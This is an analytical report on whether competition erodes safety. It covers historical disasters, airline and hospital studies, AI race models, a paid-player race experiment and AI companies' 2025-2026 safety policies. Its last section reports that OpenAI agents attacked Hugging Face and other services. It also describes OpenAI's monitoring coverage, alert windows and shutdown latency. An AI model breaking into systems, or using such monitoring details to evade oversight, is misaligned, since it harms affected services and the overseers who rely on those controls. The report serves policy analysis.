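The reactor's design mattered more. In 1986, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the UN's nuclear agency, put most of the blame on the operators. Its second report, *INSAG-7* (1992), put much more weight on the design. The reactor could become unstable at low power, and inserting the control rods for an emergency shutdown could briefly increase the reaction. Soviet specialists had observed this effect at another plant in 1983, but they neither fixed it in time nor made sure that operators understood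 it. The group also concluded that some of the operators' actions it had earlier condemned hadn't broken any rules.

Chernobyl therefore fits neither of the Center's ideas neatly. The operators were working with a reactor that had been dangerous from the start, in a system that kept important information from them. No rival pushed them, and their safety margin hadn't simply shrunk through years of small savings. The advisory group found a poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, which may have developed gradually, but that finding is much less specific than Vaughan's flight-by-flight history of the O-rings.

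### What the five cases have in common

| Case | Main pressure | Decisive step | Was a rival needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Pinto | Foreign small cars and a strict price target | A knowing saving, according to the court; Lee and Ermann disagree | Probably for the rush, but not for the saving |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Airbus, and airlines' training costs | A knowing choice to avoid simulator training, by managers who misjudged the danger | Yes |
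| Bhopal | Financial losses | Knowing cuts, with little thought for their combined effect | No |
| Challenger | NASA's launch schedule | Drift over several years, then a rejected warning | No |
| Chernobyl | Demand for electricity, but only slightly | Something else: a design flaw that operators didn't know about | No |

Of the accidents the Center cites, only the 737 MAX crashes clearly depended on competition with a rival. Its counter-examples do support its claim that catastrophes can happen without much competition, although one that it mentions more briefly, the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, is a poor example. The anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory and killed at least 66 people. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the laboratory faced no significant competitive pressure, but it was developing biological weapons during the Cold War, and their own account of military races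 implies that it had a rival.

In all five cases somebody had recognised at least part of the danger beforehand. Engineers at Ford complained about the fuel system, a Boeing test pilot lost control in a simulator, inspectors warned about leaks at Bhopal, Boisjoly wrote his memo, and Soviet specialists knew about the control rods. These accidents can therefore count as drift only if drift can occur when some people notice the danger. A better test is whether the people with the power to stop had come to regard the danger as normal. At NASA they apparently had. The evidence from Ford and Boeing is more ambiguous, because managers may dismiss a warning in the same way whether they have stopped worrying or have decided to take the risk.

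### The disasters that didn't happen

Five famous disasters can't show how much competition increases risk. Suppose 80 of 100 factories face strong competition, and 5% of factories have a disaster whether or not they face it. Four of the competitive factories and one of the others would then have disasters. Someone who studied only those disasters would find strong competition in four of the five cases, even though competition had no effect on the risk.

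Hindsight distorts the search for competitive pressure as well as the search for drift. Investigators who read thousands of emails after a crash will find a manager who worried about the schedule, but they would probably find similar emails at many companies that never had an accident. Rasmussen himself thought that companies succeed in a competitive environment by operating at the fringes of accepted practice. If so, deadlines and shortcuts should be common at successful companies too, and finding them at Boeing is weaker evidence than it seems that competition eroded safety there.

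This objection applies less to Boeing's 2011 change of plans, which Boeing made years before the crashes and clearly in response to Airbus. But the change shows only that competition affected the design, not that it makes aircraft more dangerous in general. To find out whether it does, researchers have to compare accident rates, including those of companies that were lucky or careful.

### Competition and accident rates

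In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 to see whether they had more accidents after less profitable years. Using earlier profits matters because a crash can itself cause a financial loss. She found that lower profits were associated with higher accident rates, particularly among smaller airlines.

Rose's study supports the idea that financial pressure erodes safety, and it avoids the problem of looking only at disasters. But she measured profits rather than competition. An airline can lose money because a rival cut its fares, fuel became expensive or its managers are incompetent, and incompetent managers may also make it unsafe. Her finding is closer to what happened at Bhopal than to a race between two successful companies.

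A more direct test came in 1978, when the United States stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes. Competition increased sharply, and accident rates kept falling, although many people had expected safety to suffer. This counts against the simple claim that more competition means more accidents, but the rates had already been falling before 1978 because of better aircraft, navigation and training. If technology had halved the accident rate while competition raised it by 10%, the rate would still have dropped by 45%. The record after deregulation is therefore stronger evidence against a large harmful effect than against a small one.

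Evidence from other industries suggests that competition's effect on safety depends on what customers want and can see. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 inspection stations in New York State. Stations with more local competitors were more likely to pass a car. Drivers wanted a pass, and those who failed were more likely to go elsewhere next time, so competition weakened a check that protected other people.

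Studies of hospitals in England have linked competition to both higher and lower death rates. During the 1990s hospitals competed for contracts from buyers who could see their waiting times but had no public figures on their death rates. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that in areas with more competition, waiting times fell but more heart-attack patients died. From 2006 the government fixed treatment prices and gave patients more choice, and more information about quality was available. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) found that death rates then improved more where hospitals faced more competition. With prices fixed, hospitals couldn't attract patients by being cheaper, so they had more reason to compete on quality.

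### Why flying became so safe

Several things besides the fear of losing passengers after a crash help keep competition from eroding safety in commercial aviation. Pilots share their passengers' danger. Independent investigators publish the causes of accidents, so one airline can learn from another's crash. Because airlines buy planes from the same few manufacturers, a safer engine or warning system soon reaches all of them.

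Regulation is probably just as important. A safety rule that binds every airline makes each one less afraid of losing customers to a less careful rival, since no airline can legally undercut the others by ignoring the rule. Deregulation in 1978 freed fares and routes but left the FAA's safety rules in place, so airlines competed mainly on price and service while meeting the same minimum safety standards. Under these rules, no American airline had an accident that killed many passengers between a crash near Buffalo in February 2009 and a collision over Washington in January 2025.

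The 737 MAX shows that competition can also weaken the regulatory minimum. The FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four cases during the MAX programme in which those employees failed to represent the FAA's interests. In an internal survey, 49% of the FAA employees who replied said they didn't believe safety concerns would be addressed. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the plane's certification had complied with the regulations.

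The market was also slow to correct the mistake. The crashes and the grounding of the fleet had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion by January 2020, which should give any manufacturer a strong reason to be careful. But Boeing's shares traded at $383 three weeks before the first crash and at $440 nine days before the second. For more than four months after 189 people died in a new aircraft, investors saw little reason to think the company had a serious safety problem.

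## What do race models and experiments show about cutting safety?

A *race model* is a game-theory model in which competitors knowingly trade safety for speed. Researchers can remove the rival from the model and keep everything else the same, which they can't do with a real case such as the 737 MAX, which Boeing developed in competition with Airbus. In the best-known race model of AI, two evenly matched developers who know each other's strength take no precautions at all, while a developer with no rival takes every precaution it can. Later models give less extreme results. In a 2026 experiment, paid volunteers in a similar race often chose the riskier option, though it is less clear that having a rival was the reason.

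### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. It circulated as a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute before appearing in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016.

Each team's capability, *c*, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum, *µ*. The team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the losing teams' precautions.

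A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Most companies probably fall in between. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the model, suggests a firm may prefer a rival's success to a disaster because coming first isn't a big advantage, or because a disaster would threaten the wider economy.

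The maximum capability, *µ*, determines how much a team can gain by being reckless. If *µ* is 0.1, the weakest team can overtake the strongest by giving up slightly more than a tenth of the safety scale. If *µ* is 10, differences in capability will usually be too large to overcome by cutting safety.

### Two teams and a known lead

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. Capability and safety share one scale, so a leader ahead by 0.2 can keep its safety 0.2 higher than the follower's without falling behind. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the follower has to drop its safety to just below *s* − *D*.

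The follower can also let the leader win. The leader's AI then works with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. Undercutting the leader is worth almost *s* − *D*, the chance that the follower's own AI works. The follower therefore gains by undercutting only if

*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible, because its payoff if it wins equals its safety level. But if its safety level exceeds *D*/*e*, the follower will overtake it. So it chooses *D*/*e*, or full safety if *D* is at least *e*.

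If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. At that level, the follower's expected payoff is 0.2 whether it lets the leader win (0.4 × 0.5) or cuts its own safety to overtake (0.4 − 0.2). If enmity falls to 0.25, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.8, and the chance of disaster drops to 20%.

Safety also falls steadily as the follower catches up. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader needs a lead of 0.5 to be completely safe. Each time the follower closes that gap by 0.1, the leader gives up another 0.2 of safety, until two equal teams take no precautions at all. This happens even if neither team becomes more reckless by temperament. A race model can therefore produce gradual erosion, although both teams always know exactly how much safety they are giving up.

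Safety can also erode gradually while the lead stays the same. Armstrong and colleagues describe a "ratchet effect", in which each team reduces its precautions slightly in response to the other. Suppose both teams start at full safety, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5. The follower cuts its safety to just below 0.8 and moves ahead. The leader needs only a tiny cut to move back in front, the follower makes another tiny cut, and so on. If the leader cuts 0.01 each time, it makes 60 cuts before the follower gives up. The leader's payoff is then 0.4 and the follower's 0.2, compared with 1 and 0.5 if both had stayed at full safety.

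In the model, a team with no rival always wins, so it has no reason to choose anything but full safety. This follows from the assumption that the only drawback of precautions is that they can make a team lose the race. The model leaves out budgets and launch dates. NASA had both, and it kept flying the shuttle after finding damaged seals, although it had few rivals. The model shows how a rival could erode safety, but it can't show that a team without rivals would be safe.

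### Is it better not to know?

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the case where no team knows even its own capability, so each can judge a small cut in safety only by its average effect. Cutting safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. The cut also adds a risk of *ε* in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that value is more than 1, the teams choose full safety.

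In the remaining case, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a limit of 1, so the weakest teams take the largest risks. The table shows the chance of disaster under these formulas for two sets of conditions.

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 |
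|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 78% | 86% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Risk is lowest in every column when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Teams that know they are close in capability can expect a small cut in safety to decide the race, but teams without that information can't count on it. Knowing everyone's capability is sometimes safer than knowing only one's own, because teams that see a wide gap between them have less reason to take risks.

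Adding teams increases the danger in all these examples, but it can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 5, the risk is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

The advice to keep rivals uninformed assumes, unrealistically, that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Real projects also depend on luck, so *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) varies how decisive a small lead is. In its model, races are less risky when everyone's capability is public than when each side knows only its own, unless a small lead is highly decisive.

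They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the loser's precautions matter compared with the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes. Allowing for a disaster caused by the loser fits AI better, since thieves can steal a model from the second-best developer too.

### Rewards for caution

Companies in many industries benefit from moving fast but don't abandon safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, give the example of drug companies, which gain a lot by reaching the market early. They think the most plausible reason such companies don't race to the bottom is that regulation, liability, and market forces make them bear more of the cost of their failures. AI companies face weaker versions of these incentives because buyers can't easily judge how safe a system is, regulators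 often can't either, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought anything.

The worked example shows how much liability could matter. Suppose that a winner who causes a disaster also has to pay a penalty, *L*, measured on the same scale as the other payoffs. Undercutting becomes less attractive, because the follower would be taking on that penalty along with the lead. The highest level of safety at which the follower still gains nothing by undercutting rises from *D*/*e* to

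(*D* + *L* + *DL*)/(*e* + *L*).

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, a penalty of 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. A penalty of 1.5 makes full safety possible. The race still has a winner and the lead is the same size, but the leader can be more careful without losing.

Liability works least well for the largest disasters because a company can't pay more than it owns. Askell and colleagues therefore expect companies to give too little weight to rare catastrophes. A penalty of 1.5 would mean taking one and a half times the value of a successful AI from a company that had just caused a disaster instead of building one.

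Askell and colleagues also question whether coming first is worth so much. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies find that they often do better. AI development may also be a continuing effort to stay ahead, with no finishing line. A company would then still want to move fast when rivals are close, but it would also have customers and a reputation to lose. Askell and colleagues say their own argument analyzes more pessimistic scenarios, in which coming first is at least moderately valuable.

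Safety work doesn't always slow a company down. The argument for a race to the bottom requires only that spending on safety adds less speed than spending the same money elsewhere. In some models, extra resources therefore don't always improve safety. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), cheaper computing power can raise or lower safety, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with more of it.

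### Rivals who can respond

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, but real companies can watch each other and change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety research advances at a constant fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Either firm can move ahead of safety research, but this exposes both to the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

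A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a rate *β* with its rival's. If the disaster rate is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing is no longer an equilibrium, meaning at least one firm would do better by changing its behaviour. Staying level with safety research is still an equilibrium. Between the two limits, the firms may do either.

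In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and safety research moves at half of the firms' top speed, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. The disaster rate is 0.9, and both firms would be better off if both slowed down. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. A profit-maximising firm therefore keeps racing, even though slowing down would reduce its payoff by only about 1.5%.

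Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If the disaster rate is a constant 0.3 whenever a firm is ahead of safety research, the firms race when *g* is 0.5. When *g* is 0.9, safety research moves at nearly full speed, so a firm gains little by running ahead of it. The limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and racing is no longer an equilibrium.

This model gives more reason for hope than the original because a large enough shared danger can stop a race. But this happens only if the firms know how large the danger is. Two firms that face a disaster rate of 1.2 but believe it is 0.4 will still race.

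Secrecy also has a different effect in Fudenberg and Koh's race model than in Armstrong and colleagues'. Fudenberg and Koh's firms need to see what the other is doing so that they can react. If a firm can develop an AI model internally for some time before anyone else sees it, it can build up a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms can hold back only if that delay is short. Armstrong and colleagues' teams are safer when they know less because they make a single choice and can't react to cheating.

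A race can reduce safety even if no company cuts its safety budget. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI labs during a period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab always spends 5% of its computing power on safety and chooses only how much to spend on making its models more capable. When the labs race, the period lasts 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If one rule sets the same pace for all of them, the period lasts 69 months and the risk is 4.1%.

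Most of the benefit comes from having more time to learn. After 18 months in Gan's model, safety knowledge reduces the danger to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be, and after 69 months to about 1/380. Increasing the share of computing power that every racing lab spends on safety fivefold, to 25%, lowers the risk only from 75% to 53.6%.

The 18 months and the 75% are not forecasts; they come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan adjusted the strength of the competition until the labs in the model chose that speed. The main result is the comparison between racing and a common rule, and it depends heavily on how quickly safety research produces results.

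Gan also separated two reasons labs go too fast. Each lab wants to win the commercial prize, and each bears only part of the harm its speed could cause. In the scenario with a 75% risk, removing the prize would close more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. In a milder scenario with a 25% risk, it would close 69%. The prize matters less if labs first have to bear all the harm they could cause, because bearing only part of it gives them more reason to chase the prize.

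In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that once the market is large enough, firms keep racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. AGI means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda gives the reason firms keep racing as "Because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

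The models also differ on what one careful company can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that if a firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals only partly match the slowdown, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the result depends on whether the rival would reciprocate. We can't tell from these models which kind of rivals AI companies have.

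### A race between paid players

Game theorists usually assume that players work out their best choice, which real people may not do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through the research platform Prolific and analysed the choices of 338. They paired the participants, and each played a company racing for "technological supremacy".

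In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Choosing Unsafe also earned more points that round, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for choosing Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

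Choosing Unsafe also created a risk of losing everything, which applied only to players who won or tied. The risk was the share of rounds in which a player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The table shows average earnings, in points, for players who always make the same choice.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe |
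|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Players were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that they would be. A separate test of how much players liked to gamble didn't predict their choices in the race.

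One reason may be that a single Unsafe choice could win the race. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, any lead was enough to win, so a player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds against a rival who always chose Safe would finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, that player would have only a 10% chance of losing everything and would earn 99 points on average instead of 59.

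Players were somewhat less careful in the 10% group, but Fernández Domingos and Han added that group later, and South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. After they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

The rival's last move was a much better predictor. If a player had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival chose Safe, that chance rose to about 70% after the rival chose Unsafe. This is good evidence that unsafe choices can spread between competitors, but not proof, because both players' choices also depend on everything that happened earlier in the game. People copy each other in similar ways in many repeated games that don't involve races.

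### Did falling behind make players reckless?

Fernández Domingos and Han report that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, which they attribute to a fear of falling behind. The statistical evidence for the effect is weak. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from, for example, 50% to about 57%. That result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant (*p* = 0.113) when the researchers left out the player's first move.

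After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. One difficulty is that Unsafe choices put people ahead, so the leaders include many players who like taking risks, which could hide some of the effect of falling behind. Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned this analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

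Players who were behind also had a good reason besides fear to choose Unsafe. It earned more in every round, and losers never risked losing everything, so someone who expected to lose could safely collect the extra points. By contrast, a real AI company that is far behind can still cause an accident, and its customers can still sue it.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a theoretical paper, found that if two rival states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Fernández Domingos and Han also cite earlier experiments with contests in which people often took more risks when they were unlikely to win, or when the winner took most of the prize, so the idea that competition can encourage risk has more support than this one experiment provides.

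*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) also tested seven AI models in the same race, with two to five players. The models differed widely in how they responded to their rivals and to their position, and adding players had no consistent effect. Some could repeat the rules but lost track of the state of the race, and giving them the correct arithmetic or relabelling the options could change what they did. Such simulations are cheap to run, but they are poor evidence of how people or companies behave.

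### From players to companies

The experiment with human players shows that people will often accept a known risk to win a small prize, and that many respond to a competitor's recklessness by being reckless themselves. Executives are probably not immune to this. But a company has safety staff, lawyers and a board who can object, while a player on Prolific had two minutes to decide alone, with a few pounds at stake. No AI developer can see its exact risk, but the players could see theirs on the screen in every round, so they had no opportunity to misjudge the danger or stop noticing it.

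The harm in the game also fell only on the player who took the risk. In the races that worry the Center, one company's disaster harms everyone, including careful rivals. Shared harm might make players more cautious, because they could ruin a stranger's earnings as well as their own, or less cautious, because the other player's recklessness could cost them everything even if they were careful.

The experiment's biggest limitation is that every player had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk but not the competition, so they can't say how often people would have chosen Unsafe without a rival. Some players might have chosen it anyway, because it paid more in each round even apart from the prize. To find out, researchers could have half of the players race against a deadline instead of a competitor, with the same prize and risks.

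## Have safety margins shrunk at AI companies and in militaries?

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both weakened some of their written safety commitments or made them more conditional, and both cited rivals' behaviour as a reason. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI also paused some training, monitored its models more closely and held back a model that had done badly in safety tests. There is much less public evidence about militaries. It shows that the United States is preparing to rely more on autonomous weapons, but not whether officers have less time to make decisions than before.

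### Signs of a shrinking margin

Outsiders can't measure an AI company's safety margin directly, so they have to look for signs.

| Sign | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|
| Fewer days of testing before release | Press reports about a few models, but no regular figures |
| Looser thresholds in safety policies | The published policies, which anyone can compare |
| Late or missing safety reports | The dates of reports and releases |
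| Weaker monitoring of models | Whatever companies disclose, often after an incident |
| Outside tests that finish only after staff are widely using a model | Some companies' answers to a voluntary survey |
| Less time for people to decide in a military crisis | Almost nothing |

For its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, asked AI companies whether outside testers had finished their work before employees began using a new model widely. One published answer was that some tests, including those for hacking ability, had finished by then. Another was that the tests had finished afterwards. One year's answers can't reveal a trend, but repeating the question every year could.

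*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the institute's summer 2025 grades for how well seven companies had prepared for existential risks. No company scored above a D. That suggests thin safety margins, but the margins may have been just as thin two years earlier.

A company can take more precautions and still lose some of its safety margin if its models become dangerous faster than the precautions improve. Suppose a company used to test for two weeks, with a 20% chance each week of finding a given dangerous ability. It would have found 36% of such abilities. It now tests for four weeks, but the abilities are harder to find and the weekly chance has dropped to 5%. It finds only 19% of them, even though it tests for twice as long.

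Even when a precaution has clearly weakened, the reason matters. If managers knowingly traded away safety, they may have left a document that mentions a rival or a deadline. If the precaution weakened through drift, there should be a series of small reductions. Managers may also have revised their judgement of the risk after seeing evidence that the precaution was unnecessary or that a cheaper one works as well.

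### Shorter tests at OpenAI

The best-known evidence of less testing is still an April 2025 Financial Times article, which reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing for extreme dangers and responding to any it finds.

OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built a growing set of automated tests to keep up. This is a reason to think testing had become more efficient. Smaller steps between models may also leave less to check each time. But OpenAI wanted faster tests because it was releasing models faster, as a company in a race would.

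The effect on safety depends on how the automated tests are combined with slower ones. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every model the policy covers goes through the automated tests. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results. It can ask for a "deep dive", such as an investigation by human experts, but if the model scores below the warning levels, the group may decide that nothing more is necessary.

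Suppose the automated tests catch 80% of dangerous models and a deep dive by experts catches 90%. If every model went through both, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 2% of dangerous models would get through. If only models that fail the automated tests get a deep dive, at least 20% get through, because nobody examines the ones that passed. The group can order a deep dive regardless of the scores, so the real figure depends on how often it does.

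OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under the framework. It said persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would handle persuasion through other rules, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning. OpenAI describes the change as a revised judgement of the risk. It tightened other parts of the framework at the same time, for example by tracking models' ability to improve AI itself as a separate danger.

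Outsiders can't tell from two models why OpenAI shortened its testing. The insiders who spoke of keeping up with rivals described a deliberate trade-off, while OpenAI credited better tools. To find drift, a researcher would need the length of testing for every model between GPT-4 and o3, along with the reasons people gave at the time. A steady decline from six months to three months, then to six weeks, then to two weeks, would suggest drift rather than a single order to hurry.

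### A clause about careless rivals

The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements for a type of danger if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the rival, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

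The reasoning is that safeguards achieve less once a dangerous ability is available elsewhere. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from an unguarded model, they have little reason to try to get around the safeguards on another. A weakness in this argument is that the unguarded model might later disappear. If OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards in the meantime, criminals could switch to its models.

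The last condition would prevent the complete collapse that occurs in some race models. On a hypothetical safeguard scale from 0 to 10, OpenAI might be at 9, another careful developer at 8 and a careless one at 3. If both careful developers have the same clause, each may fall to 4 but not to 3. The decline then stops well above zero, but the least careful company has determined how careful the others are. The clause doesn't require OpenAI to return to 9 if the careless developer improves.

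The requirement that overall risk not rise should prevent such a large fall, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met the requirement. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it.

Adding a clause like this doesn't reduce anyone's safety margin until the company uses it. It does show that OpenAI's managers thought about competition beforehand and decided how far they might lower their safeguards to match a rival's, which is nearly the opposite of letting standards drift. A less noticeable passage may matter more in practice because it applies to ordinary decisions. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether a new model's safeguards are good enough partly by considering the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI didn't promise to announce each time a rival's model influenced one of these decisions.

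### Anthropic drops a promise to pause

Anthropic went further in February 2026, withdrawing its commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It made the change in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's framework.

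In its written explanation, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without them, the world could end up less safe because the least careful developers would set the pace. The Center for AI Safety expects companies in a race to make this argument, and Anthropic made it despite being founded by safety-minded people.

Anthropic would deny that it traded safety for speed, since it believes that a careful company does more good at the front of the race than out of it. It may be right. In the race models, the value of stopping alone depends on whether rivals respond, and the models differ on whether they would. But every developer that considers itself more careful than average can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, nobody will pause.

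The change weakened Anthropic's promises, but it isn't clear that the company took fewer precautions as a result. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report and said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The old policy might have led to the same conclusion, but checking would require applying the abandoned rule to the new models, using test results that only Anthropic has in full.

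### The monitoring gap and the August pause

OpenAI made the opposite choice in the same month. Its agents' July attack on Hugging Face had also reached four other services, which the company didn't name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra. It had rated earlier models one level lower.

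OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Many experiments involving Astra also had to wait until their computer systems met stricter security rules. OpenAI said this work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

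According to the same document, before the breach OpenAI monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, but not every run in which a model could use tools such as a web browser. After the breach, it required monitoring for all tool-using training and tests of its stronger models.

The gap is the most plausible example of drift in the 2026 record, but the evidence for drift is indirect. Each unmonitored run that passed without trouble could have made partial coverage seem adequate, while the models became steadily better at breaking into computers. The company would then have lost much of its safety margin without weakening any rule. But OpenAI says it deliberately concentrated on the runs it considered most dangerous, as a sensible team with limited resources might. If that is right, it misjudged where the danger was. Internal discussions from before July would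 show whether anyone had proposed covering every run and, if so, why others disagreed.

Precautions such as monitoring can also slow a company down. OpenAI estimates that monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. With a fixed supply of computers, a company that monitors everything can therefore do about 83% as much work as one that monitors nothing (1/1.2). A rival that skipped monitoring would pull further ahead every month, and outsiders would probably not notice that it had skipped it until something went wrong.

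The new system tries to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the activity. A dangerous agent could therefore keep working for an hour. In November OpenAI announced that it trains its models in environments without internet access, and that an automatic system stops the work if it detects that a model has got online. Staff can also order research systems to stop a model's output, which takes no more than 35 seconds, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, so they don't include the time people need to recognise a problem.

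OpenAI was clearly more careful by the end of August than it had been in June, but it is less clear whether it was as careful as it had promised to be in 2025. In the framework, OpenAI told staff to "halt further development" of a model with critical abilities until the company had specified adequate safeguards. It paused a great deal but continued some training and testing of Astra under the new rules. OpenAI could reply that it had specified those rules as safeguards, and that it had only failed to rule out critical abilities, not confirmed them.

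OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model got that far. It was still planning the update in August, and by September it had begun to release Astra. Whether OpenAI kept its commitment depends on how much a company must do to "halt", which the framework doesn't define.

The pause is good evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, which holds that competition prevents any company from stopping. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold even after its closest rival said it saw no need to pause. Axios noted that neither company had stopped altogether. Both were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might dislike a serious accident as much as a delay.

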